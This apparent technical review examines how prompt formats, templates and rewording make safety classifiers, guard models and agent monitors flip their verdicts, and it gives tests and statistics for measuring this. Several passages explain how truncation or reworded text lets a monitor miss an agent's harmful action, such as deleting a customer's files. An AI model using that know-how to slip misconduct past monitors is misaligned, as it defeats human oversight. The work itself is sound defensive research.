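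All eight models were also less sensitive to format when the program compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of reading generated text. For Gemma 2 9B, the typical variation in accuracy between formats fell from 16 points to 1.5. An operator with access to the probabilities can make this change without retraining the model.

### Why consistency training gives mixed results

A later comparison also found little benefit from a consistency loss. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models on 48 datasets with several prompt templates each, then tested them on 11 datasets from unfamiliar tasks. The consistency loss made the Llama models' answers more alike on familiar tasks but not on new ones. Using one template per training batch usually worked as well or better. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still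 40% to 57% of performance.

Part of the difficulty is that training on different templates can push the same parameter in opposite directions. At least two templates conflicted in this way for 57% to 64% of the parameters, and the opposing changes partly cancel when a batch mixes templates. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes a way to resolve these conflicts before each update. The method nearly halved the variation per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

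These results don't directly contradict Pinneri and Louizos, who trained and tested guard models on a single task and reworded the judged text rather than the prompt. Staying consistent on one familiar task is probably easier than learning to ignore prompt wording on new tasks. But Pinneri and Louizos did not compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on labelled paraphrases, which might have produced some of the same accuracy gain.

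Training can also combine labels with a consistency requirement. *reWordBench* (2025) does this for reward models, which score answers for use in training chatbots. Its loss has one term for matching the labelled score and another for giving a paraphrase the same score. Although paraphrasing was the only transformation used in training, the models' scores also became steadier under other transformations.

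### Guard models and judges trained on varied policies

Several teams working on guard models in 2026 varied the policy during training. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) showed why this might be necessary by shuffling the policy's rules, which shouldn't matter when the rules have no order of priority. The accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a guard model that accepts custom policies, fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B, a general model, lost about three points, but the version that reasons before answering lost none.

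Li and colleagues then trained their own guard model without ever repeating a policy list. On a benchmark that shuffles the rules and removes the violated rule from some lists, the model scored 72.2%, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B. That margin is too small to show that the varied training made the model more robust.

*SingGuard* (2026) presents the same policy in full, in summary, in new wording, and with numbers or letters. It also changes what some policies permit and recalculates the correct label each time. Accuracy under the changed policies was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for a general model of similar design. This result measures whether the model follows new rules, not whether its verdicts stay the same when only the wording changes.

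*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses training data that guards against a model becoming consistent by ignoring the policy. The data pairs each image with one policy that should block it and another that should allow it, and includes rewordings of the policies. A model that ignored the policy would give the same verdict in both cases and get one of them wrong.

LLM judges have a related problem when they check a text against several criteria at once, because the other criteria can change the verdict on each one. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a judge to match the verdicts it gives when each criterion appears alone. Agreement between the two ways of judging rose from 77% to 91% for Qwen3-8B on a set of research questions, but did not improve for the larger Qwen3-32B on medical conversations. As with Pinneri and Louizos' method,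 the training target is the model's own verdict, so the training does not correct errors in that verdict.

A different approach is to read the model's internal judgment instead of its written answer. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the open models they studied form this judgment before converting it into a rating or label, and that the conversion is the fragile part. Reading the judgment directly could avoid some format effects, but it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

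### Averaging over several formats

An operator who can't retrain the classifier can run each text through several prompt formats and combine the results. *Mind Your Format* (2024) introduced this method, called a template ensemble. On a question-sorting task, averaging over five templates raised the accuracy of the largest LLaMA model from 38% to 48%.

Seleznyov and colleagues got less encouraging results from averaging probabilities. The gap between formats narrowed significantly on four of their eight models, but accuracy fell because one bad format could skew the average. Suppose p(unsafe) is 0.40 under four formats and 0.99 under a fifth. The average is 0.52, so the text counts as unsafe, although it would count as safe under four of the five formats.

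A majority vote avoids this because the bad format gets only one vote. Seleznyov and colleagues tried voting with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten tasks. The gap between formats shrank in 19 of 20 cases, falling on average from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, while accuracy hardly changed. Both models already varied much less across formats than the small ones, so voting had less variation to remove.

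Voting works best when the errors differ from one format to another. If each of five formats had an independent 80% chance of producing the right verdict on a borderline text, the majority would be right 94% of the time. In practice, all five verdicts come from the same model, so if it misinterprets the text, they will probably all be wrong.

The main drawback is that five formats require five model calls for every text. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) developed a selective version that kept 86% of the robustness of full aggregation at about twice the cost of a single prompt. They tested judges of answer quality, not safety. A filter could also save money by using extra formats only for scores near the threshold. If 5% of texts scored that close, the filter would average 1.2 calls per text, but it would miss confident verdicts that another format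 would flip.

### Fixing one format

The easiest option is to choose one format and never vary it. If the classifier always gets the same policy wording, separators and special tokens, an accidental line break can't flip a verdict. Verdicts from different months also stay comparable as long as the model doesn't change. For a guard model, the natural choice is the format it was trained on.

Subasic and colleagues found that scores were more consistent when the prompt's wording stayed the same. Five runs of the same prompt gave the same score about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. Across five equivalent wordings, the average kappa in their main table was 0.40. Three annotators per pair had rated the wordings as largely the same task, with a score of 76 out of 100.

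But a stable verdict can still be wrong. On the insult task described earlier, LLaMA-2-70B was barely better than guessing with its worst format. An operator who had fixed that format would have seen no accidental flips, and so would have had no warning that the verdicts were unreliable. Averaging over formats protects against choosing a bad one, because the result doesn't depend on a single format.

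A default prompt may also be mediocre without doing much harm. In three comparisons by Subasic and colleagues, the original prompt ranked third or fourth out of five, but its correlation with the reference scores was at most 0.02 below the best prompt's. Keeping the original prompt would have lowered these judges' average quality only slightly, though individual verdicts would still have depended on the choice of prompt.

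Even a carefully chosen format won't suit every text. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variation per example, and a single template was rarely the best or worst throughout. The format may also need to be chosen again when the operator replaces the model, since Sclar and colleagues found that a format's advantage on one model often didn't carry over to another.

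Users and chatbots can write the judged text in any form, and fixing the prompt format or averaging over several formats does not address that variation. Of the methods here, only training on reworded replies addresses it directly. An operator could fix the prompt format and use a guard model trained on reworded replies, but no one appears to have tested the combination.

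## What this means for moderation, monitoring and benchmark scores

A flipped verdict can block a harmless message, hide an agent's misconduct or change a model's place in a ranking. How much this matters in practice depends on how often verdicts flip. Estimates of that rate differ, partly because the experiments measured different things.

| What changed | Classifiers | Size of effect | Noise subtracted? | Meaning checked? |
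|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character between solved examples (Su and colleagues) | Five general models on exam questions, not safety verdicts | MMLU accuracy ranged over 16 to 46 points | No | No, but only one character changed |
| Input prompt built wrongly (Meta's correction) | Llama Guard 2 | One harmless text labelled a violent crime | No | The text was identical |
| White space and quotation marks in the judged text (*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*) | Small trained classifiers | Gaps between classifiers moved by up to 1.5 points | No, but averaged over many training runs | By design |
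| Judged text in capitals (same paper) | The same classifiers | Balanced accuracy fell by 8 to 23 points | No, but averaged over many training runs | Ten texts, by hand |
| Wording of the judge's instructions (Zhang) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Harmful rates ranged over 2 to 24 points | No | No, but the definition of harm stayed the same |
| Wording of the policy (Weng and colleagues) | Five LLM judges | Excess flip rates from −0.8% to 7.6% | Yes | By three annotators |
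| Layout of the judged text (*Judge Reliability Harness*) | Four LLM judges | Safety scores 1 to 18 points below those for repeated text | Repeats available for comparison | By human review |
| Judged text turned into a story (Eiras and colleagues) | Four guard models | False negative rate changed by −2 to +24 points | No | By human labels |
| Judged reply reworded (Pinneri and Louizos) | Six guard models | At least one flip for 36% to 75% of confidently unsafe replies, and under 1% of confidently safe ones | No | By a small language model |

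Capital letters, stories, reworded replies and reworded judge instructions had large effects on safety classifiers. Policy rewrites had smaller effects, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips. White space and quotation marks barely changed the gaps between trained classifiers, although individual verdicts may have flipped in ways that cancelled out.

Only Weng and colleagues both subtracted the noise and had people confirm that the rewordings kept the original meaning. The effects they found are among the smallest, which is some reason to discount the larger figures. A bigger reason for the difference is that Weng and colleagues report averages, while Zhang's range and Pinneri and Louizos' flip rates describe the most extreme rewordings.

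### A million messages a day

Suppose a filter checks one million messages a day and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are harmful. If the false negative rate rises from 0.12 to 0.36, the filter misses 360 harmful messages a day instead of 120. If the false positive rate rises from 0.12 to 0.18, false alarms rise from about 120,000 to about 180,000 a day.

Both increases come from Eiras and colleagues' test with stories, but from different classifiers. No single classifier got worse in both ways:

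| Classifier | Missed, original style | Missed, as stories | False alarms, original style | False alarms, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 120 | 360 | about 220,000 | about 140,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40 | 20 | about 120,000 | about 180,000 |

These daily totals are much less precise than they look, because each rate comes from only 50 texts. Llama Guard 3's extra 60,000 false alarms are extrapolated from three texts. For the HarmBench classifier, the 95% Wilson intervals for misses are roughly 60 to 240 for the original style and 240 to 500 for stories.

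The example also assumes that every message changes style at the same time. If only 5% of the traffic consisted of stories, the HarmBench classifier would miss 12 more harmful messages a day, not 240. Few operators would accept these false positive rates, because with the original style, fewer than one in 100 of the messages that Llama Guard 3 flagged would be harmful. Half of the test set was harmful, so a classifier that scores well on it can still be unusable without a different threshold on ordinary traffic, where harmful messages are much rarer.

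In the table, the HarmBench classifier flags about 80,000 fewer messages a day when they are written as stories, but it misses three times as many harmful ones. Users would complain less and reviewers would have less work, but nobody would see the missed messages unless someone checked a sample of what the filter let through. This problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### How an agent's record becomes text

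Monitoring AI agents adds another source of variation, because a program has to convert the agent's record into text before a language model can judge it. The record usually starts as structured data containing messages, tool calls, the arguments of each call and the results. The program sets the role names, writes each tool call as JSON or as a sentence, and shortens whatever doesn't fit.

*StopLoss* (2026) gives the exact input limits for a monitor that predicts whether an agent will fail at its task. The monitor receives up to three steps at a time. The program cuts each action (the agent's reasoning and commands) to 700 characters and each observation to 900. If the sequence still exceeds 1,600 tokens, the program removes text from the middle and marks the gap.

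*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a more selective method, in which a program shortens long tool results such as logs and tables, compares each one with earlier steps to deal with repetition, and cuts the text off only if it is still over the length limit.

Some shortening is unavoidable, but it can cause a change in one part of the record to remove another part. Suppose a monitor keeps the first 700 characters of each action, and an agent writes 600 characters of reasoning followed by an 80-character command that deletes a customer's files. The monitor receives the whole command. If the agent writes 900 characters of reasoning after an update, the monitor no longer receives the command.

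Even added punctuation can cause a classifier to miss a little of the end of a text. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, some classifiers read at most 256 tokens. Two of the eight versions with altered white space and quotation marks lost their last characters because the additions used up part of that limit.

Losing the command differs from the flips in the table because it changes the evidence the monitor receives. A "safe" verdict may be correct for the text it received, but as with a flip, the agent has done something harmful and the operator gets no alert.

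Other updates keep all the evidence and change only its form. A new version of a library might rename the role "tool" to "function", reorder the fields of a JSON object or add a line break after each result. Developers would normally consider these changes harmless, and a test that checks only whether the monitor returns a valid verdict would pass.

### When fewer alerts look like better behaviour

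An alert rate mixes the agents' behaviour with the monitor's accuracy. If p is the share of records with misconduct, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false positive rate, then

**alert rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f**

If a monitor flags 88% of records that contain misconduct (s = 0.88) and 1% of those that don't (f = 0.01), and agents misbehave in 2% of records, the alert rate is 2.74%. If a software update then changes the format of the records and s falls to 0.64, the alert rate drops to 2.26%, even though the agents behave as before. A team that still assumes the old accuracy would calculate that misconduct had fallen from 2% to about 1.4%.

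The mistake is especially easy to make if the company releases a new agent model in the same week, because people expect a new model to behave differently. The bias can also go the other way. Weng and colleagues' judges became slightly stricter when a version number and a review date appeared in the policy, so an administrative change could make agents look worse.

A steady alert rate doesn't show that a monitor is detecting faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the records of a simulated support desk and gave a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault, the reply was the same as in the faultless run, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, and it flagged the same share of the faultless ones. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one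 of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs.

A monitor that has lost the relevant evidence can still produce many alerts. Its usefulness depends on how much more often it flags faulty records than faultless ones, which can't be measured on live traffic because nobody knows which records are faulty.

### Disclosed incidents

OpenAI has disclosed a failure of a live safety classifier that partly resembles this scenario. Its Moderation API, which developers use to screen text, returned incorrect scores for roughly a day in September 2023, until OpenAI went back to "a previous working version" (*Moderation API returning incorrect scores*, 2023). The return to an older version suggests that an update caused the problem, but OpenAI's status notice doesn't give the cause or the direction of the errors, so formatting may not have been involved.

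Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) plans for the possibility of such failures. Anthropic runs classifiers in real time to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and runs more powerful ones offline to look for jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that defeat its safeguards. If the output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful requests, Anthropic would consider this worse than a period when a jailbreak that works on all such requests was available. It expects such periods to be rare. It also tests whether its safeguards perform consistently across its products, which could reveal a formatting error that affects only one of them.

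The most specific disclosure comes from a research paper. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports two template errors in its own tests. In one test, the program put each altered prompt inside the original prompt a second time, so the team discarded the results. The other error was a doubled start token in an early test of the general model Ministral 3 8B. The team found it because the score differed from the later, correct one by more than half a point, a tolerance they had fixed in advance. By then, the same error had affected the text that Ministral wrote for training other models. Few filter operators have an equivalent tolerance.

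Experiments and errors in public code suggest that a formatting change could weaken a live monitor without anyone noticing. This inference seems reasonable, but there is no good estimate of how often it happens.

### Confident errors after a model update

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, gives operators reason to doubt that a broken classifier will become less confident. The paper studies safety classifiers trained on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. If the language model changes, the same text gets different numbers, but the classifier was trained on the old ones.

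A shift of about one degree in the embeddings reduced the classifiers' AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is chance level. Average confidence fell by only 14%, and the classifiers gave 72% of their wrong verdicts with high confidence. An alarm triggered by low confidence would have missed most of these errors.

Sahoo and colleagues simulated the shift instead of comparing two real versions of a model, so real updates may not cause a collapse of the same size. They also didn't change any prompts, and a guard model that reads text doesn't use fixed embeddings from another model that could go out of date. The warning about confidence still applies, because the score formula has the same weakness when a program reads the score from the wrong place.

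*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) gives the example of WildGuard, a guard model that doesn't put its verdict in the first token it generates. A program that compares the label words' probabilities at that token is comparing two values near zero. The paper's remedy is to record the total probability of the label words and treat a value well below 1 as a formatting failure.

Providers can also update a model without the operator doing anything. This may be why Weng and colleagues got different figures when they repeated their main experiment. Gemini 3 Flash's repeat noise rose from 1.1% to 4.8%, and switching Claude Haiku 4.5 from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 24% of its verdicts, down from 32%.

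### What an unstated judge prompt does to a benchmark

A benchmark score depends on the judge's prompt as well as on the model being tested. If a paper doesn't publish the prompt, readers can't tell how much of the difference between its scores and another paper's comes from the models. A developer who switched from one of Zhang's prompts to a reworded version between two releases could report a 14-point improvement in a model that hadn't changed.

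Using one prompt for both models removes most, but not all, of this problem. Zhang's prompts never changed which of DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 had the higher harmful rate, but the gap between them ranged from 5.0 to 15.3 points. A paper could honestly describe the two models as fairly close or far apart, depending on its prompt.

Published scores for safety classifiers can also depend on the prompt. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives scores on ToxicChat using a short prompt that OpenAI wrote by hand from parts of its internal policies. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 79.3% on F1, which combines missed items and false alarms, slightly behind two other OpenAI models. Another company that wrote its own short prompt might get a different ranking, and readers would need both prompts to work out why.

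The choice of separator lowered the smaller open models' scores on MMLU, a general benchmark, by 18 to 29 points. Su and colleagues compare that drop to about three years of improvement in the best published scores.

Zhang concludes that the disagreement between prompts shows that safety benchmarks are "under-specified", not that their scores are inaccurate, because one of the prompts may match the intended standard well. Readers can't check this if a paper doesn't state its prompt. Papers should also state how they treat unreadable answers. Zhang excluded 4.6% of the judgments because the answers were unreadable.

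Model rankings can stay much the same even when individual results change. When Weng and colleagues compared safety scores for single trajectories under original and rewritten policies, the rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.94, but 2.9% to 7.4% of the trajectories switched between pass and fail. Changes of that size would rarely matter when two models are 20 points apart, but could easily determine which ranks higher when they are two points apart.

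### Does a flip make a classifier unreliable?

It is tempting to go straight from "verdicts flip under equivalent rewrites" to "the classifier is unreliable". The argument needs several premises:

1. The same item gets different verdicts under two forms of the prompt or text.
2. This happens more often than repeat noise would explain.
3. The two forms really are equivalent, so one of the two verdicts must be wrong.
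4. The classifier encounters such variation in use.
5. The resulting errors are frequent or costly enough to matter there.

The evidence for premise 1 is very strong. Premise 2 holds for several judges but not for GPT-5.6-sol, and most studies didn't test it. Premise 3 is fairly safe for changes in white space but less safe for stories or rewritten exceptions.

If the premises hold, each flipped item has one right and one wrong verdict, so the error rates under the two forms must add up to at least the flip rate. If 7.6% of verdicts flip, the average error rate is at least 3.8%. This is not negligible, but a judge can have much larger faults. Under the same policy, Weng and colleagues' four main judges disagreed on 12% to 37% of the trajectories. At least one judge was wrong in each disagreement, so the choice of judge mattered more in that experiment than the wording of the policy.

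Some flips occur on borderline items, such as Zhang's copyright requests, where either verdict is defensible. But Weng and colleagues also found excess flips on trajectories marked as clear in the human labels, at rates from 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini to 6.5% for Gemini 3 Flash's readable answers. Pinneri and Louizos found many flips among replies that the guard models had classified as unsafe with high confidence. An item can be borderline for a model without being borderline for people, so a classifier's flips aren't excused just because they cluster on items that are borderline for it.

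Average accuracy may stay the same when verdicts flip, in which case the flips don't matter to someone who only wants an average score on a large benchmark. But a steady average doesn't help a user whose message the filter wrongly blocked, and it can hide a rise in missed harm, much as it did with WildGuard on stories.

The strongest objection is to premise 4, since a production filter uses one template and may never encounter the alternatives that researchers tried. That is a fair reason not to treat Zhang's 24-point range as an estimate of day-to-day instability. But the template is fixed only between updates. Anthropic reports that it can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, so that it can respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Each replacement could introduce a mismatch between the prompt and the classifier. A fixed template also doesn't control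 the style of the judged text, so the evidence from stories and reworded replies still applies.

How reliable a judge needs to be depends on its use. A judge that changes its verdict on 4% of items may be reliable enough to rank models that differ widely, but not to decide whether one agent broke a rule.

### Whether several classifiers help

Weng and colleagues' judges flipped on largely different trajectories, which suggests using several judges and taking a majority vote. The overlap between any two judges was less than 20%, which is not far from what independent flips would produce. If two judges each flipped on 15% of the trajectories independently, the overlap would be about 8%. Some of the flips are noise, which is independent almost by definition, so the low overlap doesn't show that each judge has its own particular weakness. A majority vote only requires the flips to be independent,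 though.

Weng and colleagues argue that a panel flips only when most of its members flip. This is true if the members agreed at the start. If the vote was two to one, a single flip can reverse it. From the agreement between each pair, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 must have been unanimous on about 80% of the trajectories. Suppose each changes 7% of its verdicts independently, which is close to their average with noise included:

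| Starting vote | Share of trajectories | Chance that the majority changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 80% | 1.4% |
| Two to one | 20% | 12.6% |
| All | 100% | 3.7% |

The panel's verdict would flip about half as often as a single judge's. The real benefit is probably smaller, because each judge is likely to be least stable on the trajectories where the judges disagree.

Fewer flips don't guarantee better verdicts. In the AgentHarm test from *Judge Reliability Harness*, the best panel of three judges was right on 90.6% of the transcripts, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone. The panel missed 12.5% of the violations. The test used only 32 transcripts, so it could have missed a modest improvement, but it showed no sign of a large one.

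An operator who mainly worries about missing harm could raise an alert whenever any classifier flags a record. This catches more violations than a majority vote but also raises more false alarms. Three classifiers that each wrongly flag a different 1% of records would together wrongly flag 3%.

A panel's inputs also need to be somewhat independent. If one program prepares the text for all the judges and cuts off the command that deleted the files, every judge will miss it.

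## How to test a safety classifier for robustness to formatting

Any team that can run its classifier on a few hundred labelled texts can measure how much formatting affects the verdicts. The first and easiest check is to compare the prompt that the team's software assembles with the prompt the classifier should receive. This check doesn't depend on the model's answers.

### Compare the tokens first

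The comparison takes four steps:

1. **Choose about ten fixed conversations.** They should include a user message alone, a question with a reply, a conversation that the chatbot opens with a greeting, an empty message, and a text with line breaks. This set would expose several of the errors described earlier, such as a reply labelled "User" or a template that drops the message.
2. **Write out the correct prompts.** Convert each one into token numbers and store them.
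3. **Collect the real prompts.** Record the token numbers that the production software sends to the model for the same conversations.
4. **Compare the two lists.** If any position differs, hold back the release until someone can explain the difference.

The reference should come from the developer's written specification, because the template stored with a model can be wrong. For example, a user found that the template in the repository of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b didn't match the published specification (*Errors in chat template compared to spec*). Hugging Face recommends applying the template and the tokenizer in one call, which avoids duplicated special tokens in the reference.

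Some serving software makes the third step easy. Since version 0.10.2, the vLLM server can return a prompt's token IDs after applying the template, according to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*. Comparing the text isn't enough, because the same text can be split into different tokens. In the post's example, "HAVING" can be split into "H" and "AVING" or into "HAV" and "ING".

The final prompt is harder to check with hosted models. Fireworks AI's *Create Chat Completion* describes a service that accepts token IDs directly, so a team can send a prompt it has already checked. If a provider reports only the number of prompt tokens, the count can still reveal a large error, such as one moderation prompt inside another.

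vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows what such a comparison can save. An engineer ran the chat model Kimi K2 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls in a test where the developer's own service made about 1,300. vLLM had discarded the setting that adds the assistant marker, without raising an error. In some conversations, it had also turned an empty message into a list, and the template had printed the list's code into the prompt. The engineer found the missing marker by building the prompt separately and sending it straight to the model. Fixing the templates raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Kimi K2 is not a safety classifier, but comparing tokens would have caught both errors before anyone ran a benchmark.

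A match shows only that the prompt equals the reference. If the documentation contradicts itself, as Meta's does for Llama Guard 3, the team should keep both versions and test whether the verdicts differ.

### Choose the variations

The variations belong in three groups, because each calls for a different result.

| Group | Examples | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewrites | An extra line break, another separator, "yes/no" for "unsafe/safe", "Assistant" for "Agent", the policy's rules in another order | The verdicts stay the same |
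| Template errors | No start token, two start tokens, no assistant marker, the previous release's markers | None; the aim is to measure the damage |
| Changes of meaning | A deleted category, a stricter rule | The verdicts change on the affected items only |

Some changes belong in different groups for different classifiers. For example, changing the label words is an equivalent rewrite for an LLM judge but a template error for a guard model trained on a fixed set of labels.

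Mixing different kinds of formatting change in one test makes the result hard to interpret. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran five guard models on 1,445 prompts in seven formats, six taken from particular guard models and one a short generic prompt. Accuracy varied across formats by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B and by 20.7 points for ShieldGemma 2B. Most of these formats belonged to some other model, so the 20.7-point spread mainly reflects the effect of a badly wrong template. It doesn't show whether an extra line break matters or which part of the template caused the variation. Budathoki and colleagues ran separate tests on chat models, replacing the whole template in one and removing individual parts in another.

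Someone then has to confirm that the supposedly equivalent rewrites are equivalent. One reader is enough to check a blank-line change, unless the text contains code. A reworded policy needs several readers, who should look for a case where the two wordings would lead to different verdicts. Weng and colleagues had their annotators rate scope, exceptions and the other points separately before giving an overall judgement, so that a general impression wouldn't influence the separate ratings. The automatic check in their public tool tests only whether the rewrite differs from the original, has a similar length and still contains a verdict word, so a rewrite that reversed a rule could pass.

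A team that can test only a few variations should probably use most of them to vary the wording. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) gave seven models 15 versions of a prompt for judging images. (This is a different Weng from the one who led the policy study.) The versions allowed three kinds of output: a label alone, a label with an explanation, or a label with further formatted text. Differences in wording within each kind accounted for 87% of the variation in scores. Classifiers that judge only text may behave differently.

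### Add a control that should change the verdicts

Changes of meaning guard against classifiers that look stable only because they ignore their policy. Deleting one category from the policy is a more demanding control than the strict-to-lenient switch described earlier, which a classifier can pass by becoming more lenient about everything. Suppose a team takes 50 texts that violate only the fraud rule and 50 that violate only the rule on weapons, then deletes the fraud rule. Here is how three invented classifiers might respond:

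| Classifier | Fraud texts that change to safe | Weapons texts that change to safe |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy | 46 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Ignores the policy | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Becomes lenient about everything | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Testing only on the fraud texts would make the third classifier look nearly as good as the first. A policy that explicitly permits everything it doesn't forbid makes the expected verdicts clearer.

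The team should also change the text being judged. The label-flip test in *Judge Reliability Harness* rewrites a response to reverse its correct label while keeping its topic and structure. A classifier that doesn't change its verdict may be reacting only to the topic.

### Run, repeat and record

The team runs the original prompt three times to measure the repeat noise, and runs each variation once, all on the same items and with the same settings. When Weng and colleagues doubled their repeats from three to six, the noise changed by at most 0.4 percentage points and the overall excess flip rates by at most 0.8. Three runs are therefore enough for averages, but Weng and colleagues recommend six for studying individual items.

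The team should compare each variation with a single original run, not with the majority verdict of the three original runs. A majority verdict can distort both the excess flip rate, as explained earlier, and the direction of the flips. If a classifier calls an item unsafe in 10% of runs, the majority verdict will almost always be "safe", so noise alone would produce flips mostly towards "unsafe".

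For every run, the team should store the verdict, the score if there is one, whether the program could read the answer, the harm category and the human label. Several results can then come from the same data:

- **Flips in each direction.** Besides the excess flip rate, the team reports flips to "safe" and flips to "unsafe" separately.
- **Error rates.** The labels show whether the flips added missed harm, added false alarms or corrected mistakes.
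- **Parse failures.** The team calculates the flip rate once without unreadable answers and once with each of them counted as a flip, and treats the repeated runs in the same way. An operator also needs the rate under the filter's real fallback.
- **Harm categories.** An average can hide a problem confined to one category, as it did with copyright in Zhang's experiment.
- **Distance from the threshold.** Flips close to the threshold suggest borderline items. Flips on confident verdicts are more worrying, because extra checks on borderline scores would miss them.

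Measuring flip rates by category takes a lot of data. Weng and colleagues found that their judges were sensitive in different categories, with Claude Haiku 4.5 flipping more on privacy and DeepSeek-V3.2 on unauthorized access. But they included any category with at least 15 items. Three rewrites of 15 items make 45 comparisons, so a single flip moves the rate by more than two percentage points. For categories that small, raw counts are less misleading than percentages.

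The scores can also help direct human review. In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark that Weng, Li and Martin tested, the error rate was higher for the 10% of inputs whose scores varied most across prompts than for the 10% whose scores varied least. However, measures of uncertainty in the score itself were more often the better guide to which verdicts to withhold.

### An example with 1,000 items

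Suppose a team rewords its prompt and runs 1,000 items under both versions. These are invented results:

| | New prompt: safe | New prompt: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt: safe** | 585 | 15 |
| **Old prompt: unsafe** | 45 | 355 |

Sixty verdicts flipped, which is 6%. If 2% also change when the old prompt is repeated, the excess flip rate is 4%.

The flips are lopsided, with 45 towards "safe" and 15 towards "unsafe". McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 940 items that kept their verdict and uses only the two kinds of flip, b and c:

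**statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)** = (45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = **15**

If flips in both directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests and reach 15 in about 1 in 10,000. The new prompt has almost certainly made the classifier more lenient.

With 30 flips in each direction, the statistic would be zero, although just as many verdicts had changed. McNemar's test detects a shift towards one label but not general instability, so the team needs the excess flip rate as well. To put error bars on that rate, Weng and colleagues resampled their items 10,000 times and recalculated it each time. They kept all the results for an item together, because verdicts on the same item aren't independent.

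Testing many variations also produces false alarms. With 12 independent variations that have no effect, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 12 tests, it raises the threshold for the test statistic from 3.84 to about 8.2, so a statistic of 15 is still significant. Young used this correction for 45 comparisons between guard models.

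Comparing the verdicts with the human labels shows how the shift changes the error rates. If 500 of the items are harmful, and 30 of those flip to "safe" while five flip to "unsafe", the classifier misses 25 more harmful items and its false negative rate rises by five percentage points. Among the harmless items, 15 flips to "safe" and ten to "unsafe" lower the false positive rate by one point. Accuracy falls by only two points, so someone could easily dismiss the change.

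### What zero flips can show

Finding no flips in 300 items is still compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is r and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − r)^300. For r = 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

A handy approximation for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of items. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 items.

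Noisy classifiers need larger tests. Weng and colleagues give a formula for the number of items that offers an 80% chance of detecting an effect. With repeat noise of 5%, it gives:

| Excess flip rate to detect | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 185 |
| 3% | 477 |
| 1% | about 3,900 |

These are rough guides, because the formula treats the noise rate as known in advance. A small team could start with 500 items and report that its test can't detect small effects.

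### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their measurements into a Policy Invariance Score (PIS) between 0 and 1, where 1 is best:

**PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U))**

- **E** is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero.
- **R** is the share of verdict changes that go from unsafe to safe when a lenient policy replaces a strict one.
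- **U** is the share of all flips that are unreasonable, meaning that they occur on clear items under equivalent rewrites.

GPT-5.6-sol had an excess flip rate below zero, so E = 0. All its changes under the lenient policy went in the right direction, so R = 1. The whole deduction therefore comes from U, because 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable. The score is 1 − 5 × (0.3 × 0.31) = 0.535, which the paper rounds to 0.54 and calls "Fragile".

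That is hard to defend, because U includes flips caused by noise. If flips occurred at random, about 40% of them would count as unreasonable, as calculated earlier. A judge with some noise but no sensitivity to wording would score about 0.40, less than Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.47.

Another problem with U, which subtracting noise wouldn't fix, is that it measures unreasonable flips as a share of all flips rather than of all verdicts. A judge with only two flips in the whole test, both unreasonable, has a U of 1 and a score of zero. A judge with 100 flips, 20 of them unreasonable, has a U of 0.2 and can score as high as 0.70, although it made ten times as many unreasonable flips. A judge could even raise its score by flipping more often on ambiguous items.

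R has a similar weakness. It measures the direction of the changes but not their number, so a judge that changed a single verdict in the right direction would get the highest possible R. The control is supposed to detect judges that ignore their policy, but the score would barely penalize such a judge.

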